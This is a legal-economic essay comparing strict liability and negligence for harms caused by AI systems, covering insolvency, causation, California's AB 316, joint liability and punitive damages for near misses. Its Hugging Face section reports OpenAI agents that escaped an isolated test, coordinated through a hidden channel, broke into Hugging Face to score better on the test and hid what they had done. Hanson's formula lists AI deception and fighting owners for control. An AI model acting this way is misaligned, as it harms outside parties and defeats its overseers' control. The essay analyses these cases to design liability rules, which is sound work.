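The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed liability rules for runaway AI in 2023, favours strict liability where courts can't tell how much care is appropriate. AI safety is one such area. Weil reports that Anthropic, in a 2024 letter to California lawmakers, called best practices in the field "the subject of original scientific research". A jury applying negligence would have to settle questions that researchers haven't. Under strict liability, it would need to decide only whether the system caused the harm.

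Strict liability also gives developers a reason to go beyond what the industry already does. Suppose a company gives its model all the standard safety training and testing, but its own engineers doubt that the safeguards will hold. Someone gets around the safeguards and uses the model to run a huge internet scam. Weil thinks the company would probably escape liability for negligence because it had followed standard practice. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm anyway, so it would have a reason to invent better safeguards or to wait until somebody else did.

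Weil's other main argument is that courts deciding negligence cases probably won't question a developer's decision to release an AI system. Weil expects them to ask instead whether the developer used well-established safety techniques. Similarly, when an SUV driver runs someone over, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a smaller car would have done.

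A narrow negligence inquiry leaves out whether releasing a system is worth the risk, as a smaller version of the shared case shows. Suppose a system has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 50,000 people, a harm of $500 billion, even after its developer has taken every reasonable precaution. The developer has $1 trillion and could pay. Under strict liability it expects to pay $0.5 billion, so it will release the system only if release is worth more than that. Under negligence it expects to pay nothing, because it took reasonable precautions, so it will release the system for any profit.

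### The case against it

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main rule for the large general-purpose models behind today's AI systems, arguing that it takes better account of benefits to people other than the developer. Suppose the system that might kill 50,000 people would earn its developer $0.4 billion and give its users $2 billion more than they paid for it. Its total benefits would be $2.4 billion, against $0.5 billion of expected harm, but under strict liability the developer would expect to lose $0.1 billion by releasing it.

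Weil replies that governments should subsidise benefits like these directly, and that excusing developers from liability for the harm they cause is a poorly targeted subsidy. His reply holds if the direct subsidies exist. The developer in this example could also raise its price, since its users have $2 billion to spare. The objection is stronger for benefits that nobody can charge for, such as a scientific discovery that everyone can use.

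Ramakrishnan would also make negligence easier to prove. If a model did something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a human did it, victims could take the case to a jury without further evidence of a particular mistake. This would help when errors are hidden, but the developer could still win by persuading the jury that it had taken reasonable care.

#### Product liability and innovation

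Ball's objection draws on the history of product liability. He argues that many innovative industries, including Covid vaccines, rocket launches and most software, grew up where the law limited their liability. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) writes that courts expanded liability in the mid-twentieth century. By the 1980s, vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers, day-care providers and even town governments were struggling to buy insurance, because insurers couldn't predict what courts would award. Juries gave very different sums for similar injuries, and only about half the money reached victims, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under a federal scheme that compensates people for vaccine injuries.

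The share of liability payments that reaches victims is a serious problem for compensation but not for deterrence, because a firm that pays $100 million loses $100 million whoever receives it. Unpredictable awards matter more, because insurers charge extra for uncertainty or refuse to sell coverage, which can drive safe products off the market along with dangerous ones. Weil responds that strict liability holds back innovation only when the expected harm is comparable to the benefits. This assumes that juries get awards right on average and that insurers will trust them to, but insurers in the 1980s evidently did not trust them.

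#### Premature rules

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, thinks it is too early to rely on tort law. According to *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025), Frazier argues that norms around AI are still forming, that judges and state governments lack the expertise to enforce liability consistently, and that developers would face different rules in every state. He supported a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation.

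Weil draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. A regulator has to decide how dangerous AI is before writing a rule, while a court can wait for an injury and make the developer pay for the harm. If AI turns out to be harmless, liability will cost developers little. Weil adds that strict liability prescribes no safety procedures that could differ from state to state.

Frazier's worry about expertise applies to negligence, which requires judges and juries to evaluate safety techniques, but less to strict liability. Weil goes too far, though, when he writes that strict liability avoids the patchwork problem entirely, because states could still disagree about which systems it covers, which losses count and how much victims can recover.

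#### Paying twice for insurance

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, is leading the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI. He argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off. Many accident victims already have health insurance or other cover. If AI companies must insure against the same injuries, they will pass the cost on in higher prices, and people will pay for overlapping cover. On this view, strict liability is worth having only if the added safety is worth more to people than the extra insurance costs them.

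Suppose an injury costs $100,000, including an $80,000 hospital bill that the victim's health insurer already covers. Under strict liability, the developer must buy insurance for the full $100,000, even though only $20,000 was uninsured. Health insurers can sometimes recover what they paid from whoever caused the injury, which should lower the premiums they charge, but recovering the money adds legal and administrative costs.

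Geistfeld's argument is strongest for frequent, moderate injuries to customers, who pay for the developer's insurance through the price of the product. A stranger who never uses AI pays less of that cost and may get real protection. The argument is weak for catastrophes, because ordinary health and life policies were not priced for a million deaths from one cause, and even a small reduction in the risk of such an event would be worth far more than duplicated cover would cost.

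#### Tort law as a stopgap

Van der Merwe and his co-authors would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one. They see liability as a stopgap until regulation arrives and a supplement afterwards. Lawsuits can take years, most end in settlements that create no precedent, and judges sometimes limit a company's liability because the sum seems too large to be fair.

Weil thinks strict liability is underrated, because regulators are good at making companies adopt known safety practices but bad at making them discover new ones. Negligence may still do more than strict liability to prevent a disaster that the developer couldn't pay for, unless courts also charge developers for near misses, as Weil wants.

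### How insolvency can favour negligence

Suppose the hypothetical developer can halve its 1-in-1,000 risk with a precaution that costs $0.8 billion. The developer should take it, because it would reduce expected harm by $5 billion. But under strict liability, the precaution would reduce the developer's expected payment by only $0.5 billion, from $1 billion to $0.5 billion. That is less than the precaution costs, so the developer declines it.

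Now suppose the rule is negligence, and courts would treat the precaution as due care. A developer that skips the precaution expects to pay $1 billion in liability, while one that takes it owes nothing even if the disaster happens. Spending the same $0.8 billion now saves the developer the whole $1 billion, so it takes the precaution.

*Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) explains the result in terms of two subsidies. Insolvency subsidizes a careless firm, because the firm never pays for most of the harm it does. Negligence also subsidizes a careful firm, because the firm pays for none of the harm that occurs despite its care. Under strict liability, only the subsidy for carelessness remains.

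| | What would be best for everyone | Developer under strict liability | Developer under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the $0.8 billion precaution | Yes | No | Yes |
| Expected harm if it deploys | $5 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Deploys if deployment is worth more than | $5.8 billion | $1 billion | $0.8 billion |

The last row weakens Weil's argument about the decision to deploy. Strict liability deters deployment slightly more than negligence does, but under either rule the developer will deploy even if deployment is worth only a small fraction of the $5.8 billion needed to justify it. For harms this large, strict liability loses most of its advantage over negligence in deterring deployment, and it also fails to make the developer take the precaution.

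Negligence works here only if due care costs less than the $1 billion the developer expects to lose by being careless. Neither negligence nor strict liability would therefore persuade it to take the earlier $3 billion precaution. Courts can also require too much. Suppose that after the $800 million precaution halves the risk, a further $2 billion precaution would halve it again, preventing another $2.5 billion in expected harm. Both are worth taking, but if courts required both, due care would cost $2.8 billion, and the developer would take neither and accept the $1 billion expected loss. If courts required only the $800 million precaution, the developer would take it.

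The developer must also expect courts to recognise care. Skipping the $0.8 billion precaution is cheaper unless victims would then have at least an 80 per cent chance of proving negligence. The developer also needs to believe that a court will probably clear it if it takes the precaution. Even if careless developers always lost, a 40 per cent chance of losing despite taking care would wipe out the gain from the precaution. Negligence can therefore overcome insolvency only if courts can judge proper care, and Hanson doubts that they can.

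#### Precautions that prevent disasters and precautions that shrink them

Economists have also disagreed about whether negligence keeps its advantage once victims must prove that carelessness caused the disaster, since a careless developer can argue that it would have happened anyway. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest wrote that taking causation into account would not change their conclusion. Two years later, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005) found in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that it often would.

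The $0.8 billion precaution cuts the chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, so only half of the disasters that befall a careless developer are due to its carelessness. A developer that pays only for those expects to pay $0.5 billion if it skips the precaution and nothing if it takes it. The precaution therefore reduces its expected payments by $0.5 billion, the same as under strict liability. That is less than the precaution costs, so the developer again skips it.

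Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that this is no accident of the numbers. In the notation of Shavell's model, let *x*ₛ be what an insolvent firm would spend on care under strict liability, and let *x*\* be due care. Under negligence with a causation requirement, the firm takes due care only if

*x*\* ≤ [*p*(*x*ₛ) − *p*(*x*\*)]*y* + *x*ₛ.

Moving one term across gives

*x*\* + *p*(*x*\*)*y* ≤ *x*ₛ + *p*(*x*ₛ)*y*.

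But *x*ₛ is by definition the spending that minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*, so due care can't cost the firm less in total. For this kind of precaution, the 2005 paper is more convincing because it derives its result, while the 2003 article only asserts that causation makes no difference.

The model assumes that a careless firm pays in exactly the cases where its carelessness caused the harm, but real courts usually can't tell which cases those are. In most American negligence cases, victims recover everything if carelessness more likely than not caused their injury, and nothing otherwise. If the odds were the only evidence, a developer that skipped a precaution that exactly halves the risk would owe nothing, because the chance that skipping it caused the harm would be only 50 per cent. Skipping a precaution that cuts the risk by 60 per cent would make the developer liable every time, so taking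 that precaution would be worth the full $1 billion to the developer. Negligence could therefore give developers no reward for small improvements in safety and the full reward for large ones.

For precautions that make a disaster smaller, Dari-Mattiacci's two papers both conclude that negligence does better, with or without a causation requirement. The containment measure described earlier cuts the death toll from a million to 200,000 but saves the developer nothing under strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that installed the measure would owe no damages, so it would pay up to $1 billion for it. A developer that skipped the measure could argue that 200,000 people would have died anyway, but it would still owe $8 trillion for the other 800,000 deaths, far more than it owns.

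In catastrophic cases, negligence may therefore be best used to require containment measures, such as limits on what a system can reach or a reliable way of shutting it down before the damage spreads. A court would still have to decide which of these measures reasonable developers use, and the developer would have to know the answer in advance.

### Where each standard works better

Strict liability is the better rule for harms that a developer or its insurers can pay for. It makes the developer bear the full expected cost of those harms, including those that occur despite its taking care, so the developer has a reason to delay or cancel a system that isn't worth the danger. The advantage is greatest when safety practices are immature, when the developer knows much more than any court, and when the likely victims are strangers to the developer. It is smaller when most victims are insured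 customers or when much of the benefit goes to people the developer can't charge.

Negligence works better than strict liability when the harm would bankrupt the developer and courts can identify a precaution that is cheap compared with the developer's assets at risk. It suits precautions that limit the size of a disaster or cut its probability by well over half. But under negligence, victims of a careful developer get nothing, while strict liability would have given them about 10% of their losses.

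Applying strict liability to harms a developer can pay for and negligence to anything larger would give a careful developer a reason to prefer the larger disaster. The developer would pay in full for killing 50,000 people and nothing for killing a million, which few voters would accept. If legislators know enough to define due care for catastrophic risks, they could instead require developers to take it, and keep strict liability for any harm that still occurs.

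## Holding the developer responsible for what a misaligned system does

Under either negligence or strict liability, victims must connect their injury to something the developer did. A court asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act and, if not, whether a harm of that kind was foreseeable. American lawyers call these factual and proximate causation. In a standard example, a hunter hands his loaded shotgun to a nine-year-old girl, who drops it and breaks her toe. She wouldn't have been hurt if he had kept the gun, but he doesn't owe damages for the injury. Giving her the gun was careless because it might go off, and a toe broken by its weight is a different kind of harm.

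A defendant may be liable even when someone else's act comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm. If a landlord leaves the lock on a block of flats broken and a robber walks in and attacks a tenant, the tenant may still be able to sue the landlord, because the lock is there to keep robbers out. An intervening act breaks the chain of causation only when it is too extraordinary for the defendant to have guarded against.

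A developer would have a weak defense if it argued that a misaligned AI system's own decision broke the chain of causation, because a tiger's decision to bite doesn't free its owner from liability. It would do better to argue that nobody could have predicted what the system would do.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 raises both causation questions. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models in an environment it intended to be isolated. The models ran as *agents*, which take actions on a computer without a person approving each step, and they escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to a legal complaint described by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and about 700 joined the attack, looking for data that would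 help them score better in the test. The agents also tried to hide what they had done, according to reports by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, summarised in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

The attack would not have happened without OpenAI's test, which would be enough to establish factual causation under strict liability. Under negligence, Hugging Face would have to show that a precaution OpenAI skipped would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI ran the test without its classifiers, the filters meant to stop dangerous hacking. But a test of how well a model can hack may need those filters off, so OpenAI could argue that any careful tester would have done the same.

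A plaintiff could more easily argue that the missing precaution was better isolation or closer monitoring. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI ignored obvious signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. If so, acting on those signs would probably have prevented the attack.

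Hugging Face knew that an autonomous system had attacked it, but at first it did not know which model was behind the system, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It therefore could not have said whom to sue. OpenAI identified its own models on 21 July. A developer that expected a ruinous judgment would have less reason to come forward.

Courts have a partial remedy when victims can't tell which defendant hurt them. In 1948, California's Supreme Court ruled on a case in which two hunters fired carelessly and one of them shot a man in the eye. It held both hunters liable unless one could prove that the shot wasn't his. A court could treat two careless developers the same way, but the rule would be hard to extend to dozens of developers, most of whom had done nothing wrong.

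### How surprising a failure can be

Weil wants courts to adopt a "capacious concept of foreseeability" for harm caused by AI. Courts would treat misalignment itself as a foreseeable danger, so a developer would have to pay even if it did not foresee the particular failure. Otherwise, the law would excuse many of the failures that matter most. Developers can often fix the failures they predict exactly before deployment, so those that remain are disproportionately ones they did not predict.

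Suppose the hypothetical developer's engineers can list failures that account for a fifth of its 1-in-1,000 risk, and the rest comes from failures nobody has thought of. If courts make the developer pay only for failures on the list, its expected liability falls from $1 billion to $0.2 billion. The developer could reduce its liability further by listing fewer failures.

Existing law can hold a defendant liable for an accident that happened in a way nobody could have predicted. In a Scottish case that the House of Lords decided in 1963, Post Office workers had left a manhole open and surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable, and he won. A year later, England's Court of Appeal decided the case of a factory worker who was burned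 after a colleague knocked a cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. A splash was foreseeable, but the cover reacted chemically and the liquid erupted, and the worker lost. The Post Office and the factory worker's employer could both have foreseen burns, so the results depended largely on how broadly the judges described the danger.

The same choice would decide a claim over Hugging Face:

| How the court describes the harm | Could OpenAI have foreseen it? | What the description excludes |
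|---|---|---|
| An AI system hurts somebody | Yes | Almost nothing |
| A system pursues an aim its developer did not intend and harms outsiders | Yes | Harm from systems that work as intended, including most deliberate misuse |
| Models with hacking skills escape a test and break into another company's computers | Probably | Other misaligned conduct, such as fraud |
| About 700 agents coordinate through a hidden channel to get test data from Hugging Face | Probably not | Nearly everything, including the next attack |

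OpenAI's decision to isolate the test is good evidence for the third description, because isolation makes sense only if the models might otherwise reach something outside. The second description, which is Weil's, doesn't require proof that the agents had malicious goals of their own. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" fits the incident if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended.

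Weil's description still covers some harms that the law should exclude. Suppose a misaligned agent orders thousands of parcels without permission, and one of the delivery vans hits a cyclist. The agent pursued an unintended aim, an outsider got hurt, and the accident would not have happened without the developer. But the cyclist's injury is like the girl's broken toe, because nobody monitors AI agents to reduce the number of vans on the road.

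Courts could exclude such coincidences by asking whether any sensible precaution against misalignment would have made the injury less likely. If none would have, the developer should not have to pay for it. Isolation and monitoring, for example, would help prevent hacking, which developers expect, and also a type of fraud that no one had thought of. The developer should therefore have taken those precautions whether or not it foresaw the fraud.

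Liability for unforeseen harm can still deter a developer that suspects its system has a hidden flaw. The developer can estimate the chance of harm without knowing what form it will take, just as a fire insurer prices policies without knowing which house will burn. It can then respond by isolating the system better, limiting what the system can reach or delaying its release.

The broad description matters more under strict liability, where foreseeability is one of the few limits left. With that description, a developer would pay for most of the harm a misaligned system caused. Weil wants that result, but people who think strict liability already burdens developers too much have good reason to prefer a narrower test.

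A harm can also be foreseeable without being likely. In 1966, the Privy Council in London held a company liable for a fire in Sydney Harbour that started after a ship it had chartered leaked oil. The chance of a fire was very small, but a competent engineer would have known about it, and stopping the leak would have cost nothing. A 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a million people could therefore be foreseeable, though the victims would have to persuade a court that the developer should have recognised it.

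### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". They may still offer other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant who had succeeded with the argument that the statute bars. Its one example of an attempt is Air Canada, whose chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

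Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about the AI system. The final text rules out that reading. A supporter, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, told the committee that the bill would not make a plaintiff's case easier to prove.

A victim suing for negligence must therefore still prove every part of the claim, including foreseeability. Although the developer can't argue that its system acted on its own, it can argue that nobody could have predicted what the system would do. In practice, this defence could shield the developer from much of the same liability. AB 316 would do more for victims of a misaligned system if courts also accepted Weil's broader idea of foreseeability.

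### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. It wants the court to bar the company and its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission. It does not seek damages, and Hugging Face is not a party to the case, according to Constantin. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

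LASST has to show that it suffered a loss of its own. It says it diverted staff and money to deal with the hack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy.

Proving what OpenAI knew may be harder. LASST relies partly on California's anti-hacking law, which covers people who *knowingly* access a computer without permission or cause such access. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges the agents acted knowingly and OpenAI's staff caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness". AB 316 prevents OpenAI from blaming its agents, but it doesn't make the agents' knowledge OpenAI's knowledge. If a court won't attribute the agents' knowledge to OpenAI, LASST will need evidence about people at the company. The law firm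 Mishcon de Reya sees a similar gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act, which Parliament wrote in 1990 to deal with people who hack and not with companies that carelessly release a system that hacks.

State governments began by requesting information. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states demanding transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In their letter, quoted by City & State PA (2026), the states argued that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. Alabama followed with a subpoena, which its Attorney General announced on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

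California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning an activity that harms the community at large. The state says in its complaint that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Those reports don't establish that there were 80 separate cyberattacks.

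Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. General warnings prove little about a particular test, but they make it hard to call this kind of attack unimaginable. Other incidents in May and June, involving the software service RubyGems and Australian government websites, became public only after July, but they would be stronger evidence if OpenAI knew about them in time.

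OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This reply could help OpenAI argue that it took as much care as its competitors, but it would weaken any argument that the danger was unforeseeable.

California wants civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two named defendants would owe at most $400,000 between them. A court could count violations differently, and California also wants OpenAI to surrender profits from the alleged misconduct. A court order restricting how OpenAI trains and tests its models might burden the company more than these payments.

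Neither California case had produced a reported ruling by mid-November. Florida sued in June, before the intrusion, over alleged harm to ChatGPT users. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026), Florida asked a court in September to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further, and non-profits sued five AI companies on 12 November to freeze advanced AI development.

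A damages claim by Hugging Face would test tort law more directly. California's anti-hacking law lets the owner of a computer recover the reasonable cost of checking it after an intrusion, but Hugging Face, like LASST, would have difficulty proving knowledge. Negligence doesn't require knowledge, but California courts usually refuse negligence damages for purely financial losses. Hugging Face would have a stronger negligence claim if it could show damage to its property, and a court might have to decide whether altered data or a compromised server qualifies.

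### When several companies build one system

OpenAI trained the models, ran them and designed the test, so there was no other company to blame. Often one company trains a model, another adapts it for a particular task and a third sells it to users. Weil told AXRP that victims might sue all three. If a judge found that one company's step was abnormally dangerous, that company would be strictly liable, while the others might be liable only for negligence.

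Each company can argue that another caused the harm. The first might say that the second removed the model's safety training, and the second might say that the model was already misaligned when it received it. AB 316 covers all three companies but expressly allows evidence that others were at fault. The companies would also hold most of the records that could show what went wrong.

California's Supreme Court faced a comparable problem in 1944, when a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. He couldn't know which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him, so the court required each of them to explain what had happened. A similar rule for AI would encourage companies to keep good records of how they changed a model.

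Once a court has found several companies liable, it has to divide the damages among them. Under *joint and several liability*, victims can collect the full amount from any one company, which can then demand *contribution*, or repayment from the others for their shares. Under *several liability*, each company owes victims only its own share. States differ, and some combine the rules. California applies joint and several liability to economic losses, such as medical bills, but usually applies several liability to pain and suffering.

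Suppose a system causes $10 billion in harm. The hypothetical developer trained the model, a smaller company adapted it and a start-up sold it:

| | Share of fault | Assets | Pays under joint and several liability | Pays under several liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained the model | 30% | $1 trillion | $7.95 billion | $3 billion |
| Adapted it | 50% | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
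| Sold it | 20% | $50 million | $0.05 billion | $0.05 billion |
| Victims receive | | | $10 billion | $5.05 billion |

Joint and several liability makes the developer pay what the smaller companies can't, so the developer has a reason to check who is adapting its model, restrict what they can do with it or require them to carry insurance. The developer might also refuse to deal with small companies, even careful ones. Several liability avoids that problem, but victims lose almost half their compensation, and rich companies have a reason to leave the riskiest work to poor ones.

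The choice of rule matters much less for the $10 trillion harm. A developer with 30 per cent of the fault would owe $3 trillion under several liability, three times what it owns. It would lose everything under either rule unless its share of the fault was below 10 per cent. Suing the smaller companies as well would raise only another $2.05 billion, or about two cents for every $100 of harm.

#### Users who intend harm

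Whether a user's crime breaks the chain of causation between the developer's conduct and the harm depends largely on whether that crime was one of the dangers the developer should have guarded against. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) describes a case in which a woman claims that ChatGPT's underlying model fed her former boyfriend's delusions and led him to harass her. She has to show that the model's answers contributed to the harassment, and OpenAI can argue that he would have harassed her anyway.

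Florida's lawsuit raises a similar question about a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, in which a student killed two people and wounded six. He and ChatGPT had exchanged more than 270 messages, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. That count doesn't show that any of the messages contributed to the shooting, so Florida would need to identify what ChatGPT told him and how that changed what he did.

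Criminals rarely have enough money to compensate their victims, so the division of fault can determine whether anyone pays. Suppose a terrorist uses the hypothetical developer's system to kill a million people, and a jury assigns 99 per cent of the fault to the terrorist. Under several liability, the developer would pay $100 billion instead of everything it has. If the chance of the attack was 1 in 1,000, the developer's expected liability falls from $1 billion to $0.1 billion.

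The Third Restatement recommends an exception under which a defendant that fails to protect people from a specific risk of deliberate harm is liable for the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. Under that rule, the developer would again stand to lose its full $1 trillion if the victims proved that it should have guarded against this kind of attack.

#### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then run the model on their own computers or retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer can't monitor these users or take the model back, so its last good chance to prevent harm is before publication. Giving up control may already help the developer defend against a strict liability claim, and it would gain a second defence if courts treated every later change to the model as breaking the chain of causation.

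Whoever removed the safeguards may be anonymous or penniless, leaving the original developer as the only defendant worth suing. Under joint and several liability, the developer could owe damages for all the harm, even if it gave the model away and earned nothing from it, but it might owe very little under several liability, where it would pay only for its own share of the fault.

A developer could also argue that a criminal would have used another published model if its own had not existed. Courts should give this argument some weight when equally capable models were available, because withholding one more would have prevented little harm. But if courts accepted it whenever two developers had published similar models, each could cite the other's model and neither would pay. The developer that published first would have the weaker excuse, since no comparable model was available when it decided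 to publish.

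## Calculating punitive damages after a near miss

Even victims who can prove that a developer's system caused a disaster can't collect more than the developer owns. The hypothetical developer would therefore not pay for $9 billion of its $10 billion in expected harm. Robin Hanson and Gabriel Weil have each proposed recovering the difference through punitive damages, which a court would award after a smaller accident that could have been much worse. Their formulas extend an older rule for firms that sometimes escape liability for the harm they cause.

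### Dividing by the chance of paying

A firm may escape liability because its victims don't know who hurt them, or because each of them lost too little to justify a lawsuit. Suppose a leak from a certain kind of factory does $10 million of harm, but only one leak in four ever leads to a payment. The factory's owner then expects to pay $2.5 million per leak and takes too little care. If courts charge $40 million each time they do catch an owner, the expected payment goes back up to $10 million. In symbols,

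*D* = *H*/*q*,

where *D* is total damages, *H* is the harm and *q* is the chance that the firm has to pay. Of the $40 million, $10 million is compensation and the other $30 million is punitive.

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Shavell's model of a firm that can pay for the harm it causes shows why. If the firm pays *D* in only a fraction *q* of accidents, it minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*qD*. Setting *D* to *h*/*q* makes this equal to *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, which is the total cost to everyone.

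Jeremy Bentham had the same idea about criminal punishment two centuries ago. In *Penalizing Punitive Damages*, Calandrillo (2010) concludes from it that a firm that might have escaped liability should owe punitive damages even if it did nothing outrageous, and that an outrageous firm that was certain to pay should owe none. Courts have resisted this conclusion. If a firm that always pays for its $10 million accidents must pay another $5 million as punishment, it will spend up to $1.50 to prevent a dollar of harm and pass the cost on to its customers.

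A federal appeals court came close to this reasoning in 2003. Bedbugs had bitten two guests at a Chicago motel, and a jury awarded each of them $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages. Judge Posner upheld the award, partly because the motel could profit by hiding the infestation and would often get away with it. If each guest's total of $191,000 were the $5,000 injury divided by the chance that the motel would have to pay, that chance would be about 1 in 38.

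Polinsky and Shavell doubt that punitive damages do much to punish a corporation, because the money often comes from shareholders and customers instead of the employees at fault. This matters less if the aim is to change an AI developer's decisions, since the damages are then meant to fall on shareholders, who gain when the developer takes a risk.

The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 shows how the multiplier might apply to harms for which victims can't recover. Everyone knew the tanker was Exxon's, so the firm could not escape liability, and the rule would seem to call for no punitive damages. But maritime law barred recovery for much of the economic loss in fishing and tourism and for all of the emotional distress. Calandrillo, who contributed to a Supreme Court brief against Exxon, argues that punitive damages could substitute for this missing compensation. A firm's incentive to prevent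 harm weakens equally whether victims can't identify the firm or the law bars them from recovering.

### Moving the charge to an earlier accident

Multiplying the award by ten after the $10 trillion disaster would raise no more money, because the hypothetical developer could pay only ten cents for every dollar of harm and the original award would already take everything it had. The extra money has to be collected while the developer can still pay, so Weil wants courts to "pull forward" the liability and attach it to near misses.

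In the notation of the model, let *y* be the developer's assets and *r* the chance of a near miss. If a court awards punitive damages of *D* after a near miss, the developer minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*y* + *rD*.

The award that corrects its incentives is *D* = *p*(*x*)(*h* − *y*)/*r*, because the sum then returns to *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. The numerator, *p*(*x*)(*h* − *y*), is the missing liability. For the hypothetical developer, it is a thousandth of $9 trillion, or $9 billion.

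The award has to be smaller when the developer takes more care. A fixed fine for every near miss would make the system more expensive to deploy, but it would give the developer no reason to reduce the chance of the disaster, except through precautions that also prevent near misses.

Awarding damages for a near miss also goes further than multiplying damages against a motel. The motel's other guests were actually bitten, and a court could count the rooms. Near-miss damages would charge a developer for deaths that never happened. Whether the deaths happened matters little to an economist, because the developer has to choose its precautions before anyone knows the outcome, but it may matter a lot to a jury. The jury would also have much less evidence about how likely the deaths were.

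### Hanson's formula

Robin Hanson's *Foom Liability* (2023) deals with "foom", slang for a scenario in which an AI system tasked with improving itself finds a huge, secret innovation and quickly becomes vastly more capable. Its values change along the way, and its owners notice nothing until they can no longer stop it. Hanson worries about this less than some people, but he wanted a policy that would do a lot of good if the danger is real and little harm if it isn't.

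So many things must go wrong for this scenario to happen that Hanson expects many more accidents in which only some of them do. The system might try to hide its plans and fail, or break free of its owners without being capable enough to do much damage. If owners pay more the closer they come to the worst case, they have a reason to stay well away from it. Hanson proposes strict liability for these accidents, with damages of

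*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*ᴺ.

*D* is what the owner owes and *H* is the harm to the victims. Legislators would choose the other two amounts, *M*, which must be above zero, and *F*, which must be above one. *N* is the number of the following conditions that contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
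- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole property from someone other than its owner.

Suppose that legislators set *M* at $10 million and *F* at 3. A general-purpose agent steals $5 million worth of computing time from other companies, in an accident a little like the Hugging Face intrusion, and lies about it to an owner who barely monitors it. Five conditions apply: agency, a wide range of tasks, deception, negligent monitoring and theft. The owner owes ($10 million + $5 million) × 3⁵, or about $3.6 billion.

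| Conditions that contributed | Damages for the same $5 million harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | $45 million |
| 3 | $405 million |
| 5 | $3.6 billion |
| 6 | $10.9 billion |
| 8 | $98.4 billion |

The award depends far more on the conditions than on the harm. The owner would owe four times as much if the agent had stolen ten times as much, but nine times as much if two more conditions had applied. *M* keeps the award large even when an accident hurts almost nobody. With the same five conditions and only $1,000 of harm, the owner would owe $2.4 billion.

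Victims who lost $5 million would collect $3.6 billion, so some people might try to get hurt. In June 2024, Hanson added a note that most of the money should go to "a much more diffuse recipient". (He wrote that victims should get "not much more than D", but D is the entire award, so he presumably meant *H*.) Sending the money elsewhere doesn't weaken deterrence, because the owner pays the same amount. Oregon already sends 60 per cent of punitive awards to a fund for victims of crime.

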